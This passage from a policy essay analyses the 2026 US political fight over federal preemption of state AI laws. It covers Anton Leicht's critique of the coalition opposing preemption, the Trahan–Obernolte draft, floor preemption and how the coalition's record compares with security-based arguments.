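Anton Leicht had earlier criticized advocates for courting Republicans clumsily. In *The Flood*, an essay from the summer of 2026, he called this alliance "almost impossibly broad" and argued that its members agreed much more about what to stop than about what to pass. In his view, labor unions, child safety groups and populists would never trade away state laws for rules on frontier AI alone.

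Leicht's main example was the June draft by Trahan and Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and funded CAISI. In exchange, the industry would have got the preemption it wanted. Leading safety groups rejected the draft. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that associated preemption with civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements did not discuss the draft's safety provisions.

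Leicht liked the draft but conceded that it would probably have failed anyway. Leicht thought the greater harm was that other members of Congress who cared about frontier safety but disagreed with the coalition about copyright, privacy or jobs might now expect attack ads for proposing a compromise. Leicht wanted donors to fund many separate safety groups, so that Republicans, moderates and left-wing populists could each hear a case for safety that suited them.

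Leicht also set out the coalition's answer and took it seriously. Its members expect each federal offer to be better than the last, because states keep passing laws and the public is paying more attention. They also argue that Democrats will lead on technology regulation, and that no Democrat can build a majority against labor, child safety groups and public opinion.

Events since then have mostly favored the coalition. In five months Trahan moved from a three-year block on state laws to floor preemption, which lets stronger state laws stand. This partly answers Leicht's objection, because no member of the coalition has to give up a state law to support it, but it also gives companies much less reason to support a bill. Hashim estimated on the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, which would leave them four votes short of overcoming a filibuster, and the president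 would still have to sign any bill. The coalition's bet on waiting is also riskier if the danger is near, because frontier developers will have no federal duties until there is a deal.

### Compared with the security arguments

This coalition stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws for a year and a half, and all three major frontier AI bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. Security arguments achieved far less in Congress, where they produced little beyond the Pentagon's overdue AI committee. They did better with the executive branch, which agreed to research, voluntary testing and a policy on DNA screening. The comparison is not entirely fair, because stopping a proposal in Congress is usually much easier than passing one.

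Preserving states' power to regulate AI did not guarantee strong state laws. Colorado weakened its act, and Transformer reported that New York's governor cut back the RAISE Act in December 2025 after proposing to replace its text with that of California's law. The broader arguments brought people concerned about non-security harms into the coalition, but did not protect Colorado's rules on discrimination.

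The moratorium's supporters also made a security argument, but it did not persuade the Senate, even though their own party controlled it. The letter from 17 governors endorsed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" but rejected the moratorium.
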